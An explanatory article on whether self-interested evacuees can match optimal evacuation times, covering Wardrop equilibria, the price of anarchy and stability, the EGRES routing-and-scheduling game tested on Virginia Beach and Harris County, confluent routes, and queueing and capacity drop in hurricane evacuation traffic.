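# Can selfish evacuees match the best possible evacuation times? Equilibrium schedules, hurricane behaviour and guidance

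## What do selfish, equilibrium and system-optimal mean in an evacuation?

An evacuation moves people from an area that is or may soon be dangerous to a safe one. Evacuations are common in the United States. In 2017, evacuation orders affected more than eight million people, according to *Planning Considerations* (2019) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and Hurricane Irma alone led to orders for a record 6.8 million Florida residents. Officials draw the zones, issue the orders and manage the traffic, but households with cars still decide when to leave and which road to take.

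Transport scientists and game theorists study the combined effect of those separate decisions. (Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.) If every household does what is best for itself, how much later do people reach safety than under the best possible plan? "Selfish" is a technical term in this literature and implies no blame. A selfish driver takes whichever option gets their own car to safety soonest, given what everyone else is doing. A central planner would sometimes send the same car by a slower route to save time for the cars behind it.

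### Three measures of time

How much later people arrive depends on which time one measures. A person's *evacuation time* runs from the start of the evacuation until that person reaches safety, including any wait at home. *A Scalable Game-theoretic Approach to Urban Evacuation Routing and Scheduling* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, adding departure time to driving time, in a game whose players choose both a route and a schedule. *Clearance time* runs from the same start until the last evacuee reaches safety. *Time in traffic* is only the time spent on the road, including queues.

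A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 4,000 cars must cross one bridge, on a drive that takes 30 minutes when the road is empty. The bridge's capacity, the most vehicles it can pass per unit of time, is 1,000 cars an hour. When cars arrive faster than that, the surplus waits in a queue. If everyone leaves at once, the last car reaches safety after four and a half hours and the average car after two and a half, all of it spent in traffic. Now suppose officials give each car a departure slot, and households wait at home until theirs comes up. Each driver spends only 30 minutes in traffic, but nobody reaches safety any sooner. The bridge still passes 1,000 cars an hour, so the average evacuation time is still two and a half hours and the clearance time still four and a half.

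Emergency managers mostly work with clearance time, because it determines how early they must issue an order. In *Planning Considerations*, FEMA defines it as the time from the order until the last evacuee leaves the evacuation zone, or until the hazard forces anyone remaining to shelter in place. This includes the time people need to secure their homes and pack. Florida's planners use four versions, set out in the Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program's *Evacuation Study Summary Document*, and some of these stop at a county or regional boundary even though evacuees are still on the road beyond it. The planners also warn that clearance time is not any one vehicle's travel time. In their base scenarios, departures follow a 12-hour response curve, so clearance time could hardly fall much below 12 hours even on empty roads.

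Clearance time also depends heavily on stragglers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore asks for two estimates for the area around a nuclear plant, one for evacuating 90 percent of the population and one for evacuating everyone. The 90 percent figure would typically support a decision, according to the NRC's *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*.

So a plan can be the best on one measure and not on another. *Equivalent Circuit Model based Electric Vehicle Evacuation with Mobile Charging Stations* (2026) models the evacuation of electric vehicles. In one case, routes chosen to minimise the average evacuation time gave an average about 4.5 percent lower than routes chosen to minimise the longest evacuation time. Getting the slowest group out as early as possible therefore made the average evacuation slightly longer.

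### Equilibrium and system optimum

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and traffic researchers call their version a user equilibrium. The traffic version goes back to two principles that J. G. Wardrop stated in 1952. Under the first, every route that drivers use between two places takes the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. Kohl and Knight had described this pattern before Wardrop. Under the second, drivers spread over the roads so that their total travel time is as small as possible. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) surveys the later development of these principles.

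The second principle describes a *system optimum*, the routes and departure times that minimise a chosen total across all travellers. Wardrop's total was time on the road, but an evacuation planner has more reason to minimise the sum of evacuation times, including time spent waiting at home.

Wardrop's equilibrium differs from Nash's in treating each driver as too small to affect the traffic alone. According to Correa and Stier-Moses, Haurie and Marcotte proved that the Nash equilibrium of a network game approaches Wardrop's as the number of players grows, so the difference is slight for thousands of separate cars.

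A more serious problem is that evacuees have little chance to learn their way to an equilibrium. Correa and Stier-Moses describe it as the steady state that remains after travellers have repeatedly adjusted their routes. That reasonably describes commuters, who make the same trip every working day and learn which road is slow, but a family may flee a hurricane only once in ten years. For evacuations, the equilibrium is therefore better understood as a benchmark of what well-informed, self-interested drivers would settle on than as a forecast of what they will do.

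### Two roads out of town

Suppose 4,000 cars leave a town at the same moment and can take either of two roads to safety. The highway takes 20 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it. The back road is longer but never congested, so it always takes 60 minutes. Everyone leaves at once, so evacuation time and time in traffic are the same.

When fewer than 4,000 cars use the highway, it takes less than 60 minutes, so anyone on the back road would save time by switching. Drivers stop switching only when all 4,000 cars are on the highway and it takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. This is the equilibrium, ignoring differences of a single car.

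A planner would instead minimise the total number of minutes,

x(20 + x/100) + 60(4,000 − x),

which is smallest at x = 2,000. Half the cars then take 40 minutes and half take 60, for a mean of 50. Selfish choice therefore costs 60/50 = 1.2 times the optimum.

| Cars on highway | Cars on back road | Highway (minutes) | Back road (minutes) | Mean (minutes) | Last arrival (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
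| 4,000 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 60 | 52.5 | 60 |

The gap arises because drivers ignore the delay they impose on others. One more car on the highway slows every other car there by a hundredth of a minute, which adds up to 40 minutes when there are 4,000 cars. At equilibrium, the highway and the back road both take 60 minutes, so no driver has a reason to switch. A planner also counts the 40 minutes of delay to others, so the highway comes to 100 minutes against 60 for the back road. The planner would put only 2,000 cars on the highway, where a driver's own 40 minutes plus 20 minutes of delay to others equals the back road's 60.

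When there is a queue, the delay a driver causes others depends on when the driver joins it. In *Towards system optimum*, Lämmel and Flötteröd worked this out for a simulated tsunami evacuation on foot. A person who enters a queue delays everyone who arrives afterwards, until the queue has gone. If the flow is steady, these delays add up to roughly the time the queue has left to last, minus the time needed to cross that stretch of road when it is clear. On a road that lets out 1,800 cars an hour, or one every two seconds, a car that joins a queue with three hours left delays about 5,400 later cars by two seconds each, or about three hours in total, while the last car to join causes almost no delay.

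In the two-road example, the optimum leaves nobody worse off than the equilibrium. Half the drivers save 20 minutes and the other half still take an hour. But the optimum is hard to maintain, because 2,000 drivers have to accept a road 20 minutes slower than the highway. If 1,000 of them switch to the highway, they each save 10 minutes, and the 2,000 drivers already there each lose 10. The 1,000 left on the back road can still save time by switching too. *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) makes the same observation about an older two-road example, calling the optimum "unstable in a social sense" because drivers on the slow road could halve their journey time by switching.

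The last column of the table shows that the last car arrives after 60 minutes however the cars divide. An official who looked only at clearance time could not distinguish the equilibrium, the optimum and a bad plan. The problem also arises beyond this example's convenient numbers. *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (2025) includes the same complaint about total clearance time, that many different evacuations receive identical scores, and prefers a measure based on delay.

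### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

The ratio of 1.2 is an example of the *price of anarchy*, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the system optimum. A value of 1 means that the worst equilibrium is as good as the system optimum. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice, in 1920, that selfish routing wastes time. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001 (*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, 2019).

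Pigou's own example also had two roads, and its ratio is 4/3. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, describe a version with a short, narrow bridge and a long, broad freeway, where ten travellers spend a total of 100 units of time at equilibrium and 75 at the optimum. The town's ratio is lower because every car on its highway needs at least 20 minutes under any plan.

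The price of anarchy depends on how outcomes are measured, so a claim that selfish evacuees do nearly as well as possible means little unless the measure is known. Antonsen (2015), in *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows*, distinguishes three measures that are relevant to evacuations. The first is how many people are out by a given moment, which suits evacuations where nobody knows how much time is left. The second is the sum of all arrival times, and the third is the time at which the last person arrives. Other researchers compare the longest journey that any user experiences, a measure that appears in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021). For the two roads, the price of anarchy is 1.2 when measured by the sum of arrival times and exactly 1 when measured by the last arrival.

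Because some games have several equilibria of very different quality, a second ratio, the *price of stability*, divides the cost of the best equilibrium by the cost of the system optimum. Suppose two households can each take one of two roads. If they take different roads, the first household needs 30 minutes by the north road or 40 by the south, and the second needs 60 by the north or 30 by the south. If they take the same road, each needs 90. When the first goes north and the second south, their times total 60 minutes and neither wants to switch. When they swap roads, the total is 100 minutes, but this is also an equilibrium, because a household that switched alone would share a road and need 90 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 100/60, or about 1.67, and the price of stability is 60/60, or 1.

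The second ratio is the encouraging one for anyone advising evacuees. A low price of stability means that a good plan exists that nobody gains by deviating from, so an adviser could recommend it without forcing anyone to follow it. Households left to themselves might still not find that plan.

Not every comparison between planned and unplanned traffic gives a price of anarchy. In *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness*, Kim, Bodur and colleagues (2026) compared central route planning with evacuees' own route choice on the Sioux Falls network, a common test map in traffic research. Central planning reduced the worst-case evacuation time by up to 79.3 percent, so in the most extreme case the unplanned time was nearly five times the planned one. But the evacuees in this model choose among acceptable routes by a fixed score of attractiveness. They do not keep switching until no one can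 gain, so the resulting traffic need not be an equilibrium, and part of the saving may come from correcting choices that a well-informed selfish driver would not have made. Evacuation time in this study also means total travel time on the roads, with no wait at home.

### From two roads to a real evacuation

A real evacuation has queues, instructions and a warning period, all of which the two-road example leaves out. Spillback occurs when a queue grows long enough to block the roads that feed it, trapping cars that were never going to use the congested road. Antonsen notes that the simplest queueing model cannot reproduce spillback because it gives queues no physical length. Lämmel and Flötteröd reproduce it by limiting how many people each street can hold.

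Officials try to influence demand on the roads. In a phased evacuation, which the NRC calls a staged evacuation, they tell different zones to leave at different times. Compliance means following official instructions on whether to leave, when to leave or which route to take, and a household may well comply with one of these and not another. A shadow evacuation is the departure of people who were not told to leave, and their cars can delay those who were.

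How much choice evacuees have about when to leave and which route to take depends on the hazard. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming for days. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues its warnings 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, according to its *From Uncertainty to Warnings Making Watch and Warning Decisions*. NHC material for 2026 gives a similar span, generally within 36 hours, for warnings of life-threatening storm surge. Tsunamis and chemical spills allow hours at best and often minutes. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) classes them as no-notice incidents in its *Explanation of No-Notice Incidents*, because the decision to evacuate comes after the incident has begun, when officials have had no time to position staff or prepare the public. Before a hurricane, a household can choose when to leave as well as which road to take, and a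 planner can ask it to wait. When a tsunami is coming, people need to leave at once, so they can choose little beyond their route.

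## Can one evacuation schedule be both selfish and optimal?

An evacuation schedule can be both selfish and optimal in at least one model. In 2024 Kazi Ashik Islam, Da Qi Chen and four colleagues at the University of Virginia published the Evacuation Game: Routing and Scheduling (EGRES). They proved that any schedule with the smallest possible sum of evacuation times is also an equilibrium, so the game's price of stability is 1. In the routing games they built on, players choose only a route, but in EGRES they also choose when to leave, so they can wait at home instead of queueing on the road.

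The proof depends on a strict rule about full roads, and the game also has equilibria that are much worse than the optimum. *Strategic Routing and Scheduling for Evacuations* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the game, called the Evacuation Planning Game (EPG), which has a stricter rule on routes and a different worst case.

### The players and the rules

The game takes place on a map of junctions and one-way roads. Each road has a travel time that stays the same however many cars use it, and a capacity, the maximum number of cars that can enter it in one time step. Evacuees start at some junctions, and a few others are safe destinations.

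Each player represents a starting point rather than a single household. The player picks one route for all the cars that start there and decides how many leave at each time step. Cars can wait at home but not on the road, so a car's evacuation time is its departure time plus the fixed travel times on its route.

Each player tries to maximise its utility, which is minus the sum of its cars' evacuation times if its plan breaks no rule. If more cars enter a road on its route than the road's capacity allows at any step, or if any of its cars arrives after a deadline, its utility drops to a negative number so large that any permitted plan scores higher. Every player whose route includes an overfull road receives this penalty, not only the player who caused the overload.

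Islam and colleagues give an example with two players, here called West and East, each with a single car. West can drive straight to safety in two steps, or reach a junction in one step and safety in one more. East's only route goes through the same junction and also takes two steps. Each road admits one car per step. The table shows West's evacuation time plus East's.

| West's plan | East leaves at step 0 | East leaves at step 1 |
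|---|---|---|
| Junction route, step 0 | both penalised | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Junction route, step 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | both penalised |
| Direct road, step 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Direct road, step 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The optimal total is 4, with West on the direct road and both cars leaving at once. This is an equilibrium because neither car could reach safety in fewer than two steps. The equilibrium in the top row is worse, with a total of 5. West goes through the junction at step 0 and East follows a step later, because leaving earlier would overfill the last road. West could free that road by driving direct, but would still need two steps and so has no reason to switch. The price of anarchy in this example is 5/4 and the price of stability is 4/4.

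### Why an optimum is always an equilibrium

In the general proof, we start with a schedule that minimises summed evacuation time and suppose that some player could still gain by changing its own plan. The new plan must follow the rules, because the penalty for breaking them would wipe out any gain, so it overfills no road.

The other players' travel times are fixed, so extra cars on the road cannot slow them down. They could lose only if the new plan pushed a road they use over its capacity. But the only roads that gain cars are those on the deviating player's new route, and none of those is over capacity. So one player is better off and nobody is worse off, which would put the sum below its minimum. That is a contradiction, so no player can gain by deviating from an optimum.

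The proof works because no permitted deviation can hurt anyone else. In EGRES, a car may enter only if it fits into an unused slot, where it delays no one, much as passengers on a train with reserved seats may move only to an empty seat. Real roads have no such rule. A driver who joins a queue delays the cars behind, and in the example of the two roads out of town, each extra car on the highway slowed all the others.

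The argument also holds only if at least one schedule follows all the rules. Islam and colleagues guarantee that one exists by setting a very late deadline. If cars leave one at a time, first from one starting point and then from the next, no road can overfill and everyone eventually gets out. With 1.5 million cars and two-minute steps, this would take more than five years. An optimum is still an equilibrium under a realistic deadline, as long as some schedule meets that deadline.

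The same reasoning applies to any single move, not just to moves away from an optimum. Whenever a player gains by changing its plan, nobody else loses, so the sum of all scores goes up. Game theorists call a quantity that rises with every such gain a generalised ordinal potential. Because the game has a finite number of outcomes, players who keep making improving moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. The number of moves this takes could grow exponentially with the size of the game. Still, a planner could start from any workable schedule, let the players improve it in turn, and never end up with a worse total than at the start.

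### How bad the other equilibria can be

The bad equilibrium for West and East adds only one step to the total evacuation time, but the loss grows with the number of cars. Suppose each place has d cars. If West's cars go through the junction, they fill the last road for d steps, and East's cars can leave only at steps d to 2d − 1. The evacuation times then add up to 2d² + 3d. If West's cars take the direct road instead, cars leave both places from step 0 and the total is d² + 3d. West's cars take equally long either way, but with 100 cars in each place, the total is 20,300 steps if they use the junction and 10,300 if they take the direct road.

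Islam and colleagues constructed a family of networks with these same two patterns of departure. Each player has d cars. In the bad equilibrium, each player starts when the previous one has finished. In the optimum, all players start at once, on routes that do not interfere with each other and take just as long to drive.

| Players | Junctions, including starts and destinations | Drive (steps) | Bad equilibrium | Optimum | Ratio as d grows |
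|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2d² + 5d | d² + 5d | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | (9d² + 27d)/2 | (3d² + 27d)/2 | 3 |
| k | 4k − 2 | 2k − 1 | (k²d² + 4k²d − 3kd)/2 | (kd² + 4k²d − 3kd)/2 | k |

In the bad equilibrium for two players with d cars each, one car leaves at every step from 0 to 2d − 1 and drives for three steps, so the total is the sum of t + 3 over those steps, or 2d² + 5d. In the optimum, two cars leave at every step from 0 to d − 1, which gives d² + 5d. The ratio is only 7/6 with one car each, but 1.95 with 100 cars each. With k players, the network has n = 4k − 2 junctions and the ratio approaches k, or (n + 2)/4, as the number of cars grows. A large enough network of this kind can therefore make the price of anarchy as high as one likes.

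In the first version of the game the worst case is more extreme, because Islam and colleagues also penalised any player whose route was not confluent with the others'. Routes are confluent if, once they meet, they stay together to the end. In their example, two players with M cars in total share a narrow road and leave one car at a time. Wider roads could take all the cars at once, but a player who switched to one alone would create a fork and be penalised. The cars' evacuation times add up to (M² + 3M)/2 steps in the bad equilibrium and 2M in the optimum, so the ratio is (M + 3)/4. With 100 cars it is above 25.

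They also proved an upper limit on the price of anarchy for EPG. Every car needs at least one step, so no schedule can total less than M. In an equilibrium no car leaves after step M − 1, and no drive can take longer than τ, the sum of the travel times of all the roads in the network. The price of anarchy is therefore at most M − 1 + τ. For a county with 1.5 million cars, this allows an equilibrium total more than a million times the optimum, so the limit has no practical use. Like the other worst-case results, it excludes equilibria in which somebody takes the penalty.

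### Confluent routes

EGRES allows routes that are not confluent, and its optimum is an equilibrium either way. But the method for computing equilibria requires confluent routes, so all the experiments use them.

Golin, Khodabande and Qin (2017), in *Non-approximability and Polylogarithmic Approximations of the Single-Sink Unsplittable and Confluent Dynamic Flow*, compare a confluent plan to exit signs in a building, where everyone who passes a given point follows the same sign. The routes form trees whose branches merge on the way to safety. This is useful to emergency planners because, according to Hasan and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning*, drivers who meet no forks hesitate less, and officials can close the roads that the plan leaves unused. A confluent plan exists whenever every starting point has some path to safety.

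The confluent rule leaves some useful roads empty. Hasan and Van Hentenryck measured the effect for the Hawkesbury-Nepean region north-west of Sydney, where a dam failure would cause massive flooding and 38,343 vehicles would have to leave. They looked for the shortest clearance time with and without the rule, then ran the resulting plans in a traffic simulator that models each vehicle's speed, following distance and lane changes. They repeated the exercise with contraflow, the use of inbound lanes for outbound traffic.

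| Case | Planned, forks allowed (minutes) | Planned, confluent (minutes) | Simulated, forks allowed (minutes) | Simulated, confluent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current population | 260 | 335 | 343 | 399 |
| Triple population | 675 | 925 | 998 | 1,148 |
| Current population, contraflow | 195 | 225 | 274 | 249 |
| Triple population, contraflow | 475 | 560 | 830 | 705 |

The confluent rule added 29 percent to the calculated clearance time for the current population and 37 percent for three times as many people. In the simulator the difference shrank to about 15 percent, and with contraflow the confluent plan was faster for six of the eight population sizes tested. Traffic that merges onto one road causes less delay at a junction than streams that cross or split. The models that show a large increase in clearance time leave out the delays that the rule is meant to prevent.

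The rule also makes the best plan very hard to find. Golin and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a confluent plan whose clearance time is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest possible. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for the average evacuation time.

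A simpler result in the same paper shows why the problem is hard. Suppose 1,000 cars start in one place and 2,000 in another, on a network whose roads each admit one or two cars per step. If the two groups can use entirely separate routes, with only two-car roads for the larger group, three cars can leave at every step and the last leaves after about 1,000 steps. If no such pair of routes exists, every confluent plan has a bottleneck that passes at most two cars per step. The evacuation then takes about 1,500 steps, and the average evacuation time is also 50 percent longer. A method that always came within, say, 40 percent of the best average could therefore be used to tell whether the two routes exist. That question is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for answering it would prove P = NP.

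### Taking turns

An equilibrium is much easier to find than an optimum. The Sequential Action Algorithm, which Islam and colleagues introduced along with the game, finds an equilibrium by going through the players once.

1. Put the players in some order, for example at random.
2. Let the first player choose its best route and timetable on an empty network.
3. For the next player, remove every road that would create a fork in a route already chosen. The player can then either take a route of its own to safety or join an existing route and follow it to the end.
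4. For each possible route, send as many cars as the remaining capacity allows at every step, starting at step 0, until all have left.
5. Give the player the option with the smallest sum of evacuation times, reserve its slots, and move on to the next player.

There are too many routes to try, so the algorithm considers only the quickest route for each level of capacity. The quickest route overall may not be the best. If a neighbourhood has 4,000 cars and its quickest route admits ten per step, the last car leaves after 400 steps. On a route that admits twenty, the last car leaves after 200 steps, so it arrives sooner even if the drive takes a few steps longer.

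After one pass, nobody can gain by switching to another confluent plan. Any plan that fits around everyone else's routes and slots at the end would also have fitted at the player's own turn, when fewer routes and slots were taken. The player chose the best plan available at that point, and its score has not changed since, because travel times are fixed and later players may not overfill its roads. This argument depends on the same two assumptions as the proof about the optimum.

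The order in which neighbourhoods choose their routes can affect whether the schedule is optimal. If East chooses first, it takes the junction route at step 0, West's best remaining option is the direct road, and the result is the optimum. If West chooses first, its two routes are equally good for it, but one of them leads to the bad equilibrium. Neighbourhoods earlier in the order have priority, and the last ones fit into whatever gaps remain.

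Those gaps can make timetables awkward. In an example from the first version, three cars from one starting point leave at steps 0, 1 and 2. Cars from a second starting point join the same route further along, so one can leave at step 0, none at steps 1 to 3, and the rest from step 4. Hasan and Van Hentenryck warn that such stop-start schedules are hard to enforce. They compare one such schedule with another in which the 569 evacuees in a zone start leaving at minute 85 and continue at a rate of 25 every five minutes until the zone is empty.

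The algorithm's computing time grows polynomially with the numbers of junctions, roads and cars. But the hardness results also imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a fixed factor of the best confluent plan on every network. How close this one comes on a particular map is an empirical question.

### Virginia Beach and Harris County

Islam and colleagues tested the algorithm on Virginia Beach, Virginia, and on Harris County, Texas, which contains Houston. They took the roads from commercial map data and the households from a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that resembles the real one. Each household leaves in one car for a safe point on a major highway at the edge of the area.

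| | Virginia Beach | Harris County |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 3,522 | 1,338 |
| Roads | 7,003 | 1,751 |
| Players | 501 | 374 |
| Households | 165,000 | 1.5 million |
| Deadline | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Mean cost relative to lower bound | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.069 |

For each place they drew 30 random orders of the players, which gave 30 equilibria, and added up the evacuation times in each. To find the best confluent plan, they wrote an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers (here, a yes or no for each road). A commercial solver could not finish solving it, so the true optimum is unknown, but the solver did prove a lower bound, a total that no confluent plan can beat. Each ratio in the table is an equilibrium's total evacuation time divided by this bound.

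In Virginia Beach, the average equilibrium was at most 3 percent worse than the best confluent plan, and the order of the players made almost no difference. In Harris County, the excess was up to 17 percent and varied more. The first version of the paper covers only Harris County but gives more detail. The ratios of the equilibrium to the lower bound ran from 1.06 to 1.36, with a median of 1.17 and a mean of 1.18. The solver's own plan was within 4.5 percent of the optimum, so the lower bound cannot be far below the optimum, and the average equilibrium was between about 13 and 18 percent above the best confluent plan.

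A 17 percent loss is large enough to matter. In their 2022 planning paper, Islam and colleagues reached an average evacuation time of 2.2 hours on a Harris County network of the same size, also with fixed travel times. Seventeen percent of that average is roughly 20 minutes per household.

The algorithm is also fast. The table gives running times in minutes for three time-step lengths, and the algorithm's times are averages over its runs.

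| | 2-minute steps | 1-minute steps | 30-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Beach, integer program | 28 | over 120 | over 120 |
| Virginia Beach, Sequential Action Algorithm | 14 | 20 | 27 |
| Harris County, integer program | 56 | over 120 | over 120 |
| Harris County, Sequential Action Algorithm | 34 | 36 | 37 |

The integer program needs a copy of every junction and road for each time step, so halving the step roughly doubles its size. With steps of one minute or less, the solver found no workable plan within two hours. With two-minute steps, the algorithm has a smaller advantage, taking about half as long as the solver. But each run yields only one equilibrium, and trying 30 orders for Harris County one after another would take 17 hours. The solver's plan in the first version was also better than the average equilibrium. A planner could instead start from that plan and let the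 neighbourhoods improve it in turn. If this process finished in reasonable time, it would lead to an equilibrium within 4.5 percent of the optimum.

### What the ratios measure

The players in these experiments are whole neighbourhoods, with about 330 households each in Virginia Beach and 4,000 in Harris County. Each neighbourhood minimises the sum of its residents' evacuation times, so its households cooperate, and some wait for hours to let others go first. A single household may well have a reason to depart from the plan. Suppose West has ten cars and East has two. West sends its cars down the direct road one at a time, and the last reaches safety after 11 steps. East's cars leave early, so the junction route is free for anyone leaving from step 2 on. The last household in West could leave then and be safe after four steps, without delaying anybody. That household would gain by switching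 routes, but neither neighbourhood can gain by changing its plan, because each must use one route for all its cars.

Confluence limits the result in a similar way. The algorithm ensures only that no neighbourhood can gain by switching to another confluent plan, so one might still do better by leaving the shared route at a junction. The penalty prevents this in the first version of the game but not in EGRES, so the 60 equilibria may not be equilibria of the full game. The benchmark is also confluent. If letting routes fork would save as much in Texas as was calculated for an area near Sydney, the gap to the best unrestricted plan would be considerably larger than 17 percent.

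The 1.17 figure is also not a price of anarchy, because that ratio requires the worst equilibrium, and 30 random orders are a tiny sample of the possible ones for 374 players. The highest value in the first version's sample, 1.36, shows only that the price of anarchy there, measured against the best confluent plan, is at least 1.3 after allowing for the slack in the lower bound. The sample does suggest that disastrous equilibria like those in the constructed networks are not typical of these two road maps when players choose in random order.

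All these figures concern the sum of evacuation times. The theorem does not hold for clearance time, which is when the last car arrives. For example, suppose a neighbourhood has ten cars and a choice of two roads. The short road takes one step and admits one car per step, so the cars arrive at steps 1 to 10, for a total of 55. The long road takes five steps and admits two cars per step, so they arrive at steps 5 to 9, for a total of 70. The neighbourhood prefers the short road because its total is lower, even though the last car would arrive one step earlier on the long road. The schedule with the best clearance time is therefore not an equilibrium.

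The road model also understates evacuation times. The Harris County network includes only major roads, and a car's time is counted from when it enters one, which leaves out the drive there from home. The first version has six safe points, so getting 1.5 million cars through them in 15 hours means almost 17,000 cars an hour at each, enough to fill more than eight lanes at 2,000 cars an hour per lane. The 2022 planning paper calculates capacity as a road's speed times 250 cars per kilometre of lane. At 100 kilometres an hour, that gives one lane a capacity of 25,000 cars an hour, more than ten times what a real motorway lane can carry. If the game experiments used the same formula, their evacuation times are much too short, and the ratios between them might change on realistic roads.

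Islam and colleagues list travel times that depend on traffic as an open question for their first version, including whether an equilibrium would still exist. In their planning work, they used fixed travel times to estimate that one plan for Harris County would get everyone out in 5.77 hours. When they simulated the same plan with cars that slow each other down, it took 24.29 hours.

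## Does the schedule remain an equilibrium once roads can form queues?

In EGRES nobody takes a slot on a full road, because the penalty outweighs any gain. Real drivers who reach a full exit join a queue and get out in the order they arrived. A household can then get out sooner by leaving earlier, which delays the cars it gets ahead of, so the optimal schedule is no longer an equilibrium.

### Two zones and one exit

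Suppose zones A and B have 1,000 cars each and share an exit that passes 1,000 cars an hour. Assume the drive to the exit takes no time. The schedule gives A the first hour and B the second, and each zone's cars leave at an even rate, so no queue forms. On average, A's cars get out after half an hour and B's after an hour and a half.

If B's cars also leave in the first hour, 2,000 cars reach the exit in that hour, and half of them are still queueing when it ends. A car that leaves at 20 minutes gets out at 40 minutes, and one that leaves at 60 gets out at 120. The mean evacuation time is now one hour in both zones, which is half an hour shorter than before for B and half an hour longer for A.

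The proof from EGRES fails here because it relied on no permitted move hurting anyone else. With a queue, B gains exactly as much time as A loses, so the sum of evacuation times does not change.

The schedule is no more stable if each household decides for itself. A household in B with a slot at 90 minutes could leave at 30 minutes and save an hour. It would delay each of the 1,000 cars with slots in between by 3.6 seconds, or an hour in total.

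B can do better still by sending all its cars at the start, ahead of nearly everyone in A. If A does the same, everyone leaves at once. That is an equilibrium, because any household that left later would join the back of the queue. The table compares these cases. A vehicle-hour is one vehicle queueing for one hour.

| Departures | Outflow (cars an hour) | A's mean evacuation time (hours) | B's mean evacuation time (hours) | Clearance time (hours) | Queueing (vehicle-hours) |
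|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the first hour, B in the second | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Both in the first hour | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| A in the first hour, B all at the start | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,500 |
| Everyone at the start | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Both in the first hour, with capacity drop | 900 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 1,222 |
| Everyone at the start, with capacity drop | 900 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 2,222 |

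As long as the exit passes 1,000 cars an hour, the mean evacuation time over both zones is one hour and the clearance time is two hours. The exit is never idle, so the departure times don't change how many cars have got out by any given moment. They only affect which cars have got out and whether the others wait at home or on the road. The price of anarchy for evacuation time at this exit is therefore 1, even though the planned schedule is not an equilibrium.

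Defecting does harm by increasing time in traffic from zero to 1,000 vehicle-hours or more. Waiting in a car uses fuel and leaves people exposed if the storm comes early. At seven metres per car, a queue of 1,000 cars in one lane is seven kilometres long, enough to block junctions that other evacuees need.

Evacuation takes longer if the queue reduces the outflow. With a capacity drop of 10 percent, the 2,000 cars need 2.22 hours and the mean evacuation time rises to 1.11 hours. B's households still gain by leaving early, because their mean stays below the 1.5 hours the schedule gave them until the drop reaches a third.

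### Outflow in real evacuations

Traffic counts from hurricanes support the idea of a capacity drop, but leave its size uncertain. Dixit and Wolshon (2014), in *Evacuation traffic dynamics*, compared traffic during Hurricanes Ivan, Katrina and Gustav with traffic on ordinary days. During the evacuations, flow rose to a maximum and then fell to a lower rate, which lasted for several hours or until there were too few cars to fill the road. They suggest treating the maximum as the road's true capacity. A planner who assumed a road could sustain that maximum all day would underestimate how long the evacuation takes.

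The 10 percent figure comes from bottleneck research that Wolshon (2008) cites in *Empirical Characterization of Mass Evacuation Traffic Flow*. That research puts the outflow from bottlenecks about 10 percent below the capacity given in the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference. Wolshon's own data come from 67 permanent counters in Louisiana during Katrina in 2005. Most freeway lanes peaked at 1,300 to 1,600 vehicles an hour. The highest reliable count was 1,919, in one lane of Interstate 10 just past the Mississippi bridge at Baton Rouge. Sensors recorded 2,555 in a New Orleans lane, but they probably counted some vehicles twice because roadworks had shifted the lanes.

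From these counts, Wolshon suggested flows that planners could expect a road to sustain.

| Type of road | Manual's capacity (vehicles an hour per lane) | Suggested for evacuations (vehicles an hour per lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1,700–1,900 | 1,300–1,500 |
| Freeway, contraflow lanes | no figure | 1,000–1,200 |
| Four-lane highway with uncontrolled access | 1,600–1,800 | 800–1,000 |
| Two-lane rural highway | 1,700 in ideal conditions | 500–1,000 |

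The freeway figures are more than 20 percent below the manual's, so a 10 percent capacity drop cannot explain the whole gap. A counter downstream of a bottleneck can record only the cars that the bottleneck lets through, and some roads may have had too few cars to fill them. On five of nine urban freeway sections, the evacuation peak was below the ordinary peak of the previous three weeks.

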